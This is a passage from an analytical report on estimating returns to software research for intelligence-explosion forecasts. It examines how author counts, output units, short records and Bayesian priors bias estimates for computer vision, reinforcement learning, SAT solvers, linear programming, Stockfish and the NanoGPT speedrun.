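Miscounting could matter a lot for computer vision, where the count is limited to deep learning. An analyst could instead use one broad measure for every field, such as the growth of about 7% a year that Forethought used for US programmers and computer science graduates. The ratio would then be about 13 for vision, 11 for reinforcement learning, 5 for SAT and 1.6 for linear programming. Few people would believe the first two numbers, since most programmers do nothing to improve image classifiers. But the estimates for SAT and linear programming barely change, because their author counts grew at 7% to 8% a year. The close agreement among vision, reinforcement learning and linear programming therefore depends on using a narrow count for the two young fields.

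### Whom the author counts include

Even a count with the right scope may include people who don't develop solvers. Airlines, factories and power companies all use linear programming, and a paper on scheduling aircraft crews could presumably carry OpenAlex's linear programming label even if its authors only ran an existing solver. The SAT label has a similar problem because satisfiability is also a central topic in the theory of computation, and many people who study it never write a solver.

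No published count separates people who build solvers from people who use or study them, so the size of the error is unknown. By the growth-rate rule, the error does not affect the ratio if the two groups grew equally fast. For linear programming, the ratio would be about 3.7 instead of 1.5 if the number of people building solvers grew by only 3% a year, and one if it grew by 11% a year.

The counts also leave out people who build solvers but don't publish. GAMS's *Progress in MINLP Solver Technology* (2022) describes solvers for linear and mixed-integer programs as heavily dominated by companies, whereas academics can still build careers working on solvers for nonlinear problems. GAMS sells optimization software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the records of progress fit its description. Bixby measured mixed-integer progress on successive versions of two commercial products,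 CPLEX and Gurobi.

Companies also continue to enter the market. The review *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists solvers launched by Cardinal Operations in 2019, Alibaba in 2020, Huawei in 2021 and 2024, and Lenovo in 2022. Some of these solvers now rank among the best in public benchmarks. The launches came too late to affect an author count that ends in 2018, but they suggest that a company can do a lot of solver research without appearing much in the academic literature. Companies do appear there sometimes, since the paper by Koch and colleagues lists Fair Isaac, which sells solvers, among its authors' affiliations.

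For linear programming, the output may come largely from companies while the input comes largely from universities. The ratio would still be right if company teams had grown as fast as the number of academic authors, but there seem to be no published figures on team size. Growth in company teams would also be hard to interpret, because a new entrant that spends years catching up with existing solvers adds to research input without advancing the best available software.

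The quality of researchers may also have changed. Erdil and colleagues, citing work on research spending, note that an additional researcher may be less productive than the average one. If so, author counts overstate the growth of research input, and the estimated r is too low. Suppose the average author in 2022 was half as productive as the average author in 2012. In vision, this would remove one of the roughly nine doublings in the author count and raise the ratio from 1.45 to about 1.6. In linear programming, the count doubled only about twice in twenty years, so the same fall in productivity would raise the ratio from 1.5 to about 2.9. Small errors in measuring input therefore matter much more in fields where the author count grew slowly.

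### When progress attracts researchers

All of these corrections assume that research input drives progress, but progress may also attract research input. Graduate students choose subjects that seem promising, and funders prefer fields with recent successes. This could explain why the ratios for vision, reinforcement learning and linear programming are so similar, with the number of authors growing 0.6 to 0.7 times as fast as software efficiency in all three.

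Reverse causation doesn't always bias the estimate. Suppose fields differ only in theta, so that progress is easier in some than in others. The easier fields improve faster and attract more researchers, but the Jones law still describes how those researchers affect progress, so the ratio still equals r once growth is steady.

The estimate does go wrong if something outside the count makes a field more promising each year. Faster computers or ideas from a neighboring field could speed up progress and also draw in new authors. The analyst then credits the authors with gains that came partly from elsewhere, and the ratio is higher than r. Mathematically, this is the same as a missing input. If theta grows over time, balanced growth requires

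growth rate of A / growth rate of I = r + (growth rate of theta) / (β × growth rate of I)

so the bias is larger when research input grows slowly, as it did in SAT and linear programming.

The most extreme possibility is that authors have no effect. If lambda and beta were both zero, efficiency would grow exponentially by itself. The number of authors could still follow, growing at two thirds of that rate, and the ratio would then be 1.5 in every field even though doubling the number of authors would achieve nothing. This is hard to believe, since solvers don't improve without anyone working on them. But a single average growth rate per field can't rule out a milder version, in which extra authors add much less than the ratio suggests.

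Reverse causation also biases the chess estimate, and the direction of the bias depends on when Stockfish's contributors test most. If they test more when progress has stalled, the fit understates the effect of testing.

Erdil and colleagues couldn't find an instrument for chess. A suitable one might be a company's donation of many computers to Fishtest for reasons unrelated to chess, since any change in the pace of progress afterwards would probably be due to the extra testing. They doubt that an instrument would fix the economy-wide estimate, because instruments usually reduce bias but add noise.

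### Choosing an input and testing it

Erdil and colleagues suggest that the right input is the one with which the Jones law best fits the output record, and that any serious candidate should at least fit better than a model in which input has no effect. They report that often no available input meets even this standard. The count of chess tests does, but the research series for the US economy doesn't, and the four author counts can't be tested.

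The best-known criticism of input choice concerns chips. In the online essay *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues question the finding that doubling chip density took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. They reduce this figure in four steps. Each ratio in the table is the 35% annual growth of chip density divided by the growth rate of researchers that the step implies over 43 years.

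| Step | Increase in researchers | Growth-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original figure | 18-fold | 5.2 |
| Leave out research unrelated to semiconductors | 8-fold | 7.2 |
| Assume that half of the remaining research concerns uses other than denser chips | 4-fold | 10.9 |
| Assume that the average researcher became a quarter as productive as talent moved to other fields | none | no finite value |
| Assume that aging companies became half as efficient at research | a fall by half | no meaningful value |

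The first step has the best support. Guzey and colleagues point out that only about 10% of Intel's patents in the 2010s were for semiconductors, and Bloom and colleagues had already calculated the 8-fold figure as an alternative. The other three steps are assumptions. Guzey and colleagues extrapolate the one about talent from studies of how often mathematically gifted young people of slightly different ability later earned patents and doctorates. They call the exercise hypothetical and consider it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed to double chip density stayed constant.

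Every step raises the estimated returns, so the criticism makes chips look even less like the US economy. The measured alternatives alone range from about 2.6, when the count is limited to Intel or to Intel and AMD, to 7.2 for the 8-fold figure. If two reasonable counts for one of the best-documented technologies differ by almost a factor of three, the author counts for software could easily be wrong by as much. An error that large could move any of the four author-based estimates except SAT's from above one to below one. An error in the other direction could raise linear programming to the current SAT estimate.

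Erdil and colleagues think the failure of the economy-wide test strengthens Guzey and colleagues' criticism, because a good fit would have been some evidence that Bloom and colleagues had chosen the right input. Erdil and colleagues are also cautious about their own author counts, but write that even if these are poor measures of research input, the results for the four fields are still useful as a demonstration of the method.

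## Explanation four: the records are short and the statistics fill the gap

Even with the right outputs and inputs, four of the five software estimates would depend on one average growth rate per field. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes, that average is enough to find r if the field was in balanced growth, but it cannot show whether the field was growing that way. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the Jones law to the long chess record and combined the four short records with assumptions about the missing history. Both methods gave lower estimates than the growth-rate ratio.

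### How a field's past distorts the ratio

Progress depends on all the research a field has done so far, including the work from before the record began. When lambda is 1, A^β is proportional to accumulated effort, counted in researcher-years, so output grows r times as fast as accumulated effort. The growth-rate ratio, however, divides output growth by the growth of yearly effort. This means that

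growth-rate ratio = r × (growth rate of accumulated effort / growth rate of yearly effort)

In balanced growth, accumulated effort and yearly effort grow at the same rate, and the ratio equals r. In a young field, each year's work adds a lot to a small stock, so accumulated effort grows faster than yearly effort and the ratio overestimates r. The ratio underestimates r in a field with a long past that has only recently begun to expand, because accumulated effort there grows more slowly than yearly effort.

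Suppose that lambda is 1 and the true r is 0.8. Yearly effort starts at 100 researchers and grows by 7% a year for 20 years, which roughly quadruples it and adds about 4,400 researcher-years. The ratio depends on how much research the field had done before the record began.

| Researcher-years before the record | Growth of accumulated effort at the start | Output after 20 years | Growth-rate ratio | True r |
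|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% a year | 6.2 times as high | 1.30 | 0.8 |
| 1,429 | 7% a year | 3.1 times as high | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 2% a year | 1.7 times as high | 0.36 | 0.8 |

The balanced stock is 1,429 researcher-years because a yearly effort of 100 researcher-years adds 7% to it. With a smaller stock, an economist would conclude that returns were well above one. With a larger stock, the same field would look almost as unproductive as the whole US economy.

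A longer record reduces the error only slowly. With a starting value of 500 researcher-years, the ratio is 1.55 after 10 years, 1.30 after 20, 1.09 after 40 and 1.00 after 60. With a starting value of 5,000, the ratio is still only 0.57 after 60 years.

Dividing by the growth of accumulated effort instead would give 0.8 in all three cases. Davidson and Houlden (2025) define r this way in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, but this requires knowing how much research was done before the record begins. Erdil and colleagues note that few fields have followed the same Jones law indefinitely far back, and that it is hard to know how early a starting point has to be.

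The size of the error also depends on lambda. Erdil and colleagues prove that if research input rises steadily and lambda is large, the growth-rate ratio comes close to r regardless of the field's past, because the most recent and largest efforts get nearly all the weight in the accumulated sum. When lambda is small, early years count almost as much as later ones, so the past affects the ratio for longer.

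### How much past research could change the four estimates

The next table uses the same arithmetic to show how much the missing history matters in each field. It gives r for different amounts of earlier research, with lambda set to 1 and the published growth rates treated as exact. The earlier research is measured in years of work at the pace of the record's first year.

| Field | Growth-rate ratio | Past research in balanced growth | r if past research was 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |
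|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.6 years | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 2.2 years | 1.2 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 12 years | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 14 years | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

Vision's r is the least sensitive to assumptions about earlier research. Its author count grew about 600-fold, so nearly all the research in that count took place during the record, and even a thirtyfold difference in earlier research only doubles r. The linear programming count grew only about fourfold, and r is above one only if earlier research amounted to more than about five and a half years of work at the 1998 pace. If the number of authors had long been growing at the same 7% a year, earlier research would amount to 14 years of work at the 1998 pace, and the ratio of 1.5 would be right. Faster growth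 before 1998 would mean less earlier research and a lower r, and slower growth would mean more earlier research and a higher r.

Newer estimates have the same problem. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses OpenAI's record since November 2022 and estimates continuous annual growth rates of about 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. With a weight of about two thirds on compute, the ratio of software growth to input growth is about 0.96. Ho and Whitfill assume that software efficiency has grown at a constant rate, but they consider the evidence for this quite weak because reasoning models may have sped up progress. The same growth rates imply an r of about 1.4 if the research OpenAI could draw on in 2022 was worth three years of work at its pace then, and about 0.7 if it was worth only three months.

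### What a longer record adds

Even a second observation helps. In the example with 500 researcher-years of earlier work, output grows about threefold in the first decade but only about twofold in the second, despite twice as much research. An economist with both figures could see that research productivity had fallen.

Bloom and colleagues estimate beta from a fall of this kind by dividing the decline in research productivity, in logarithms, by the rise in output over the same time. Applied to the two decades, their method gives an r of about 1.0, much closer to the true 0.8 than the 1.30 from the single average. Erdil and colleagues derive a correction for the error from averaging over long periods, which brings the estimate to about 0.83. They find the error is only a few percent for the US economy, where the averaging periods are a decade long and the record covers most of a century.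 They still advise against the method, because anyone with enough data to use it could use a more exact one.

The chess record has 255 observations, enough to show whether Stockfish's progress slowed as the program improved and whether it sped up when testing increased. The growth-rate ratio of 2.4 is 2.9 times the fitted r of 0.825 because, in the fit, A^β grew 2.9 times as fast as the effective yearly input, I^λ. On this reading, Stockfish was a young field whose accumulated effort was growing much faster than its yearly effort.

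Erdil and colleagues call this the case in which the growth-rate ratio performs worst. The gap doesn't depend on how many Elo points a doubling of computation is worth, because a different conversion multiplies both estimates by the same factor. If the other four ratios were also too high by a factor of 2.9, r would be between 0.5 and 0.6 for vision, reinforcement learning and linear programming, and about 1.4 for SAT. We have no reason to expect the same factor elsewhere, since it depends on Stockfish's own history. But the Stockfish case shows how wrong a ratio can be in a real software field, even over a decade.

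The 2020 jump from Stockfish's neural network explains part of the gap, but probably not most of it. The jump raises the average growth rate, and so the ratio, while the fitted model treats it as rare good luck. Excluding the jump would lower the ratio to 0.825 only if the jump had multiplied efficiency at least 14-fold, which is about three quarters of the doublings between 2013 and 2021 in the LessWrong experiment.

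The jump also makes the fitted value less certain than its standard error of 0.15 implies. If Erdil and colleagues had treated it as ordinary progress, efficiency would have seemed to grow quickly late in the record, when growth should slow under the model. The fit would probably have given a lower beta and a higher r. They note that jumps of this size are uncommon even in their simulations of the fitted model. They also compare two versions of the Jones law that differ only in how random variation scales with research input, and report that the choice substantially affects lambda, beta and r in practice. The standard error is based on the assumption that their chosen version is right.

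### What Bayesian updating does with one observation

Erdil and colleagues had a single change in efficiency for each of the other four fields, and many combinations of beta, lambda, theta and random noise could have produced it. The Bayesian update raises the probability of the combinations that make the observed change likely and lowers the probability of the others.

Erdil and colleagues gave beta and lambda the same half-Cauchy prior, which covers only positive numbers and gives unusually high probability to very large ones. Its median is one, and its central 90% range is 0.08 to 12.7. Since r is lambda divided by beta and the two priors are independent, r and 1/r have the same prior distribution. The vague prior on r, with its 90% range of 0.027 to 37.5, therefore has a median of exactly one.

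All four posterior medians lie between one and the growth-rate ratio. The last column of the next table gives the distance from the ratio to the median as a share of the distance from the ratio to one, with both distances measured in logarithms.

| Field | Efficiency doublings in the record | Growth-rate ratio | Posterior median | Share of the distance to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 13 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 2% |
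| SAT solvers | 10 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 9% |
| Linear programming | 3 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 82% |

The prior on r is too spread out to explain this by itself, although the pattern looks like the usual effect of a prior centered on one, which matters most when the data are uninformative. On a logarithmic scale, the formula that Erdil and colleagues give makes a return of 1.5 only 3% less probable than a return of one, and a return of 4.17 about 27% less probable. If this prior were the main influence, the SAT estimate should have moved further than the one for linear programming.

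The model also needs an assumption about theta, which sets the pace of progress. Theta has awkward units, so Erdil and colleagues couldn't give it a simple prior directly. They instead placed a prior on how fast the field was improving when the record began, relative to its pace in balanced growth, which is r times the growth rate of the number of authors. They chose this reference pace so that exponential growth in both research and efficiency would be typical.

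This assumption replaces the missing records of earlier research. It implies that a field starting well above the reference pace had little earlier research, and that one starting well below it had a lot. For linear programming with a lambda of 1, the prior's 90% range for earlier research runs from about one year to about 175 years of work at the 1998 pace. A further adjustment, which keeps efficiency from falling below zero in the model, raises the starting pace when beta is below one, especially when random variation is large. A higher starting pace accounts for more of the observed progress, leaving less to attribute to r.

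Erdil and colleagues warn that the choice of reference pace is "quite significant." They write that, with a single observation, the update tends to attribute progress much slower than this pace partly to diminishing returns, which means a low r. The prior on r favors values around one, so it would raise a ratio of 0.5, whereas the reference pace can lower an estimate whatever the ratio is.

We can't tell from the four results which effect was stronger, because all four ratios are above one, and both effects lower the estimate in that range. A field with a ratio below one would help separate them, as would repeating the calculation with a reference pace three times as fast or a third as fast. Erdil and colleagues do not report such a check, although their code is public.

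Their approach has a good defense. The prior range for r covers a factor of about 1,400, and a single observation narrowed it to a factor of 3 for vision and 13 for linear programming. A prior that treats r and 1/r alike makes returns above one as likely as returns below one. Erdil and colleagues warn against basing the prior on beliefs that come from already knowing the data, because that counts the same evidence twice. They prefer the method to the growth-rate ratio because the ratio depends on the same Jones law and gives no measure of uncertainty. Epoch AI describes the method as far from perfect but better than earlier approaches.

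A prior with a median of one puts equal probability on r being above or below one, but it still pulls the estimate toward one. If the data are weak, the posterior median will stay near one, as it did for linear programming. Someone who expected software to resemble crops or the whole US economy would have started with a median well below one, and would probably have ended with a linear programming estimate below one. The prior and the time-scale assumption therefore explain why linear programming seems to belong to a group of fields with returns near one. They explain little about vision or reinforcement learning, whose estimates barely moved from their ratios, and nothing about chess, which Erdil and colleagues fitted without a prior.

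One observation per field is not enough to test whether the Jones law fits, so Erdil and colleagues say their intervals understate the full uncertainty and the model's conclusions are of little value if the model is wrong. Chan and colleagues add that earlier work has validated such models against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in vision or reinforcement learning.

### Records that begin at a breakthrough

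The vision record begins in 2012, the year of AlexNet. Researchers tend to start measuring a field once it has begun to improve quickly, so records rarely include the stagnant years before a breakthrough. The Go record that covers a single year after AlphaGo Zero is an extreme case.

A new method gives researchers many untried ideas at once. Under the Jones law, the field then behaves like one with little accumulated effort, where progress is fast at first and slows as the easy ideas run out. If the record covers only the fast years, its growth-rate ratio overstates r. Counting only the new specialists, as the vision estimate does, lowers the estimate. For vision, nobody knows which effect was larger.

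A single breakthrough also shifts the estimate more when the record is short. One that doubles a program's efficiency overnight adds about 7 percentage points to the average yearly growth rate over ten years, but 23 points over three. If research input grew by 23% a year, as in chess, the breakthrough would raise the growth-rate ratio by 0.3 in the ten-year record and by 1.0 in the three-year one.

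The gains from some breakthroughs also run out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes "growth spurts," in which researchers improve one part of a system much faster than the rest. Suppose a program spends 90% of its computation on one task and 10% on another. By repeatedly reducing the computation needed for the first task, researchers can cut the total almost tenfold, and progress will look rapid. After that, further gains on the first task barely reduce the total, and efficiency grows only as fast as researchers can improve the second.

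Conditions during the record may not last either. Davidson and Houlden argue that hardware grew quickly in recent years, so researchers could find easy improvements at each new scale, where nobody had tried to design algorithms before. If hardware stopped growing, these easy improvements would run out. They correct for this by using the 16-month doubling time that Hernandez and Brown measured instead of the 9 months behind the published vision estimate, which lowers their running estimate for AI software from 3 to 1.7. They acknowledge that the correction may be too large, because Hernandez and Brown held accuracy fixed and the hardware required to reach it shrank over time. Chan and colleagues also think rapid growth in compute has probably biased estimates of r upward, since some measured progress may have been possible only because of the extra compute.

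Even if r stayed at 1.44 in vision, the field would need another 600-fold increase in authors to keep the same pace over the next decade. If the number of authors doubled only every five years, efficiency growth would eventually slow to one doubling every three and a half years.

A record that starts with a breakthrough isn't always a bad guide, because more breakthroughs may follow. Stockfish's breakthrough came seven years into its record, and transistor density grew steadily for more than four decades while engineers replaced one manufacturing method after another. A long record that includes several breakthroughs and the quiet periods between them gives a better average than one that starts at the best moment. The four short software records can't show such a pattern, because each has only one growth rate.

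### Returns near a limit

The Jones law assumes that r stays constant as a field advances, although returns must fall to zero at a fundamental limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of kernels, the small programs that do a chip's basic calculations. If they already use 50% of the chip's capacity, researchers can improve them by at most a factor of two.

Davidson and Houlden's model lowers r by a fixed amount with each doubling of efficiency, until r reaches zero at a ceiling. They guess that AI software is about ten tenfold gains in efficiency from its ceiling, so an r of 1.7 would fall by 0.17 with each gain. They expect about three such gains by 2030, so they lower their estimate of r for that time to 1.2.

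If returns in vision had fallen at the same rate, r would have dropped by almost 0.7 over the roughly four tenfold gains in the vision record. The published average of 1.44 could then mean that returns started at about 1.8 and had fallen to about 1.1 by 2022. The 2022 figure would be more useful for predicting the next decade, but a single growth rate for the whole period can't show whether returns fell or stayed constant.

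Davidson and Houlden say that their assumption about the decline "could easily be very wrong in either direction." Returns might drop steeply while software is still far from the limit, for example if the remaining improvements require huge experiments that nobody can afford. Or they might stay near their current level until software is within a factor of ten of the limit. The distance to the limit is also mostly a guess, ranging from 6 to 16 powers of ten for the first AI systems that can do all AI research. Starting from 1.7, the return would fall by 0.28 per tenfold gain at the short end of that range and by 0.11 at the long end.

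## Where the explanations disagree and which evidence can separate them

All four explanations can account for a software estimate above one, so the estimates alone cannot show which is right. But the explanations imply different results if we recalculate an estimate with a different input, unit or range of years, or apply the same arithmetic outside software. For each recalculation, the table compares the result we should see if software ideas are plentiful with the result we should see if a rival explanation is right.

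| Recalculation | If software ideas are plentiful | If a rival explanation is right | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count compute as well as people | r stays above one | r falls to one or below, because author counts missed a faster-growing input | Linear programming falls to about one or below, SAT stays above one, vision and reinforcement learning could go either way |
| Measure output in another unit or at another scale | r stays above one in any reasonable unit | r crosses one | Chess and vision both cross one |
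| Use only later years | r stays about the same | r falls, because the record began in a fast phase | The ratio for vision falls on one measure |
| Apply the method to narrow fields outside software | r is lower than in software | r depends on how people measured each field, not on whether it is software | Crops are lower, chips are higher |

### How strong the existing evidence is

The results for compute depend on an assumed weight, because nobody has measured how much compute contributes to research in any of these fields. The nearest attempt, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, concerns AI companies. Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative price of researchers and compute to estimate how easily one can replace the other. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments on the largest systems,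 the same data implied that the two are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution near zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra compute. Whitfill and Wu say their data on research compute and wages are limited, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the findings inconclusive.

The evidence on units is stronger, because anyone can redo the calculation with the same data. But a return that falls below one when the unit changes doesn't show that ideas are scarce.

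Hernandez and Brown's vision record allows a rough check for later years. The efficiency of reaching AlexNet's accuracy was 4.3 times the original by 2014, 21 times by 2017 and 44 times by 2019, so it doubled about every 11 months at first, then every 16, then every 22. If the number of authors doubled every 13 months throughout, the growth-rate ratio fell from about 1.1 to 0.8 to 0.6. We should see such a fall if the record began just after a breakthrough. However, some of the slowdown may have occurred because few researchers in 2019 were still trying to match a 2012 network with less compute. The author count also probably grew faster than average in the early years, which would make the first ratio lower and the fall smaller.

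For SAT, Grace's figures for 2007 to 2011 give progress of 5% to 15% a year. Dividing this by the published author growth gives a ratio between 0.6 and 1.7 for those years, far below the 4.17 for the whole period. The two estimates use different sets of problems, so the gap isn't evidence of a decline, but it does show how much the SAT estimate depends on one output rate.

The comparison with fields outside software is also weak, because Bloom and colleagues mostly inferred research input from spending, whereas the software estimates mostly count authors. An easy check would be to count authors on corn breeding and chip design papers in OpenAlex, in the same way as for SAT solvers. If corn had a ratio near 1.5, much of the gap between software and crops would come from the counting method. If its ratio stayed near 0.3, the counting method would be an unlikely cause of the gap.

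### How far off the inputs would have to be

The growth-rate ratio is one when research input grows as fast as output. The table compares this break-even rate with the measured growth in the number of authors. The last column shows how many times more the true input must have grown than the author count over the whole record for the ratio to be one.

| Field | Length of record | Output growth per year | Measured input growth per year | Input growth per year at which r is one | Undercount needed over the record |
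|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 10 years | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 18-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 years | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 3.3-fold |
| SAT solvers | 21 years | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 250-fold |
| Linear programming | 20 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 2.1-fold |

Linear programming's ratio is the easiest to bring down to one by correcting the measure of research input. Its author count rose a little over fourfold in twenty years, and the ratio would be one if the true input had risen ninefold. The count would then be understating annual input growth by less than four percentage points, and company staff or computers that it leaves out could easily account for that gap. The fitted estimate of 1.08 is closer to one than the ratio is.

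If mismeasured input explains the estimate for reinforcement learning, the error per year must be larger than in the other fields, but the record covers only four years, so the total error is still modest. The number of authors rose about sixfold in that time, and actual input would have had to rise about 21-fold. Author counts leave out compute, which experiments in this field use heavily, so an omission of that size is plausible.

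In vision, the author count rose about 600-fold, but the true input would have had to rise about 10,000-fold to bring the ratio down to one. Miscounting people could not plausibly explain that gap, although rapid growth in compute might. The estimate is much more sensitive to errors in output. The ratio would also be one if efficiency had doubled every 13 months, and Hernandez and Brown measured a doubling time of 16 months for training.

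SAT has by far the largest margin against errors in input. Growth in input would have to be undercounted 250-fold to bring the return down to one, and no correction for people or compute is likely to be that large. But the 250-fold figure assumes that solver speed doubled at the rate of Moore's law. If solvers had instead gained only 20-fold, like the hardware that Koch and colleagues measured, an undercount of about 3.5-fold would be enough. SAT therefore has the least reliable output figure of the four fields, and measuring solver speed directly would do more to settle its return than any improvement in the author count.

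Chess starts below one, and a modest change in the Elo value of a doubling would lift it above.

Counting papers instead of authors changes the estimates little. Ho and Whitfill used paper counts to repeat the Bayesian estimate for vision and reinforcement learning and to add one for language models. Chan and colleagues report the resulting central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9. This agreement only weakly supports the earlier numbers, because both counts leave out compute and unpublished company work.

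### Experiments on the sources of software gains

Earlier statistical work estimated that better algorithms made the main training stage of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To test directly what software gains depend on, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain in controlled experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small networks, changed one design feature at a time, and measured the computation needed to reach a fixed error on text not used in training.

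Most of the changes saved less than a factor of two, and together they saved less than a factor of ten. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other published work that the innovations they didn't test would add less than another factor of ten. The total gain on small networks would then be less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold estimate.

They also found that the gains partly overlap. Multiplying the savings from the individual changes predicted a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency, but a network with all of the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient, which is a third fewer doublings. This weakens the argument that software has high returns because its improvements multiply. The improvements do multiply to some extent, but adding up the separate returns to each part of a system would overstate the total.

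The rest of the 22,000-fold gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that processes text one word at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extrapolating this trend, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. The move to Transformers and a better rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more training text made up 88% of this gain, measured in logarithms.

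Measured progress therefore depends on the size of the network. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites work by Gundlach and colleagues that puts the gain at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scales. The faster rate gives 2.3 times as many doublings a year. With the same growth in researchers, the growth-rate ratio would also be 2.3 times as high, so a field with a ratio of 0.8 at small scale would have one of about 1.8 at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues add that progress can look exponential compared with one older algorithm and nonexistent compared with another.

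These results support the explanation based on units, because the choice of scale changes r by more than a factor of two. They also support the explanation based on missing inputs. The large gains appeared only because developers kept training larger models, with computation rising about fourfold a year. Counts of authors do not include that computation. We cannot tell from the experiments how much of the effect each explanation accounts for.

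*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a case-by-case review of algorithms. Some advances work equally well with little computation, but the most influential ones tend to need a lot. The review covers a limited selection of algorithms, so it adds only modest support.

The experiments call for caution too. Epoch AI points out that none of them used more than 10^18 operations, while the conclusions about 2023 concern systems trained with about 10^23. The dependence on scale might itself change over those five powers of ten. The experiments also leave out most gains from better training data, which Epoch AI thinks are important, partly because language models improved during 2025 without much growth in training computation. If better data explains much of the progress, the author counts omit another input, the people and companies that produce the data. One supplier,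 Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion as of August 2025.

### A contest with fixed rules

If software gains came only from larger scale, progress would stop once everyone had to use the same small amount of computation. A public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, comes close to testing this. Contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its error on a standard collection of web text falls below a fixed value, and the fastest program holds the record. Because the hardware and target are fixed, the training time measures software progress without a statistical model.

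*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether AI systems can reproduce the contest's improvements, lists the early records. The time fell from 45 minutes to 7.8 minutes in nine steps. Measured in doublings of speed, about 44% of that gain came from changes to the network's design. About 21% came from a change in how the network represents word positions, together with a better learning rate, and about 20% came from Muon, a new optimizer, which controls how the network adjusts itself during training. The remaining sixth or so came from using the hardware better, for example through a newer version of the programming framework.

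*Aster* (2026) reports that the record was 96.8 seconds by early 2026 and that an AI system then reduced it to 95.2, which is 28 times as fast as the starting program. The contest's public code dates from 2024, so this speedup took at most a little over two years, and efficiency doubled at least every five or six months. This shows that software can improve quickly at a fixed small scale.

The contest doesn't contradict the much slower small-scale progress that Gundlach and colleagues found. They counted arithmetic operations, while the contest measures time, so it also rewards better use of the chips. Contestants also started from a plain program and tuned everything to one task. Over a longer period, progress was slower than in the contest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language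 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Training speed therefore doubled about every nine months, the same as the published rate for vision.

Progress in the contest also appears to have slowed. In *Progress over Points* (2025), AI systems that started from the record program of August 2025 found versions that ran in about 173 seconds. The earlier 15-fold gain had taken at most twenty months, or at most about five months per doubling, while the next 1.8-fold gain took about six months, or about seven months per doubling. Recent contributions from AI systems have been speedups of only 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. The slowdown fits the prediction that returns look highest at the start of a record, but we don't know whether the contestants' effort rose or fell over the same period.

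Researchers can't estimate r from the contest without a measure of effort. But its records are public, so they could count the contributors and ask them how many training runs each improvement took. This would probably give the cleanest output series of any software field, with far more than one observation.

### Tests that remain to be done

For Stockfish, an analyst could replace the count of tests with two series, the number of developers who submit tests and the computer time the tests use. Each test has an author, a number of games and a time limit, so both series should be recoverable. Fitting the Jones law with each series alone, and then with both, would show which best predicts progress. If compute mattered and the number of developers did not, author counts would be a doubtful measure of input in the other fields too.

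Extending the data from 2023 to 2026 would make the estimate of r only slightly more precise. Stockfish has supplied about 25 observations a year, so three more years would add about 80 to the existing 255. If the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, it would fall from 0.15 to about 0.13. Distinguishing a return of 0.825 from one at the usual 5% level would require a standard error of about 0.09, and so almost twenty more years of data. Splitting the extended record in half would reveal only changes in r of about 0.5 or more. The square-root rule is rough, and a longer record would probably reduce the error somewhat more because testing and efficiency would vary more. The new data would be more useful for comparing inputs and for checking predictions on years without a jump like the one in 2020.

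SAT solving and linear programming need a different test. Koch et al. and Fichte et al. compared only solvers from the start and end of the period. Running a solver from every year on one machine would give about twenty observations per field, enough to see whether progress slowed as the software improved. With the problems and time limit of the SAT experiment, each solver would need at most 50 hours, so twenty solvers would take about six weeks on one computer, running one problem at a time. Old solvers would need longer limits to measure fairly how much slower they are, and the problems should come from several periods because developers tune their programs to the problems they know. The results would replace the Moore's-law figure behind the SAT estimate, and testing both small and large problems would show how much the results depend on size.

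Ho and Whitfill propose experiments on AI research, including one that would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much software progress each group makes. Random assignment would remove the bias that arises because promising projects attract more resources. Under the Jones law with a Cobb-Douglas input, a tenfold budget multiplies the pace of progress by 10^(λw), where w is the weight of compute. With the chess estimate of λ, about 0.4, the multiplier is about 1.6 if compute has half the weight and about 1.2 if it has a fifth. Researchers differ so much in productivity that it would be hard to tell these two cases apart in a small study. The speedrun would suit the experiment, since a record run now takes less than 13 chip-minutes.

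Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Whitfill and Wu wrote in 2025 that they planned randomized trials, but none of the ten latest items on Epoch AI's list of its work, which runs to September 2026, appears to report one.

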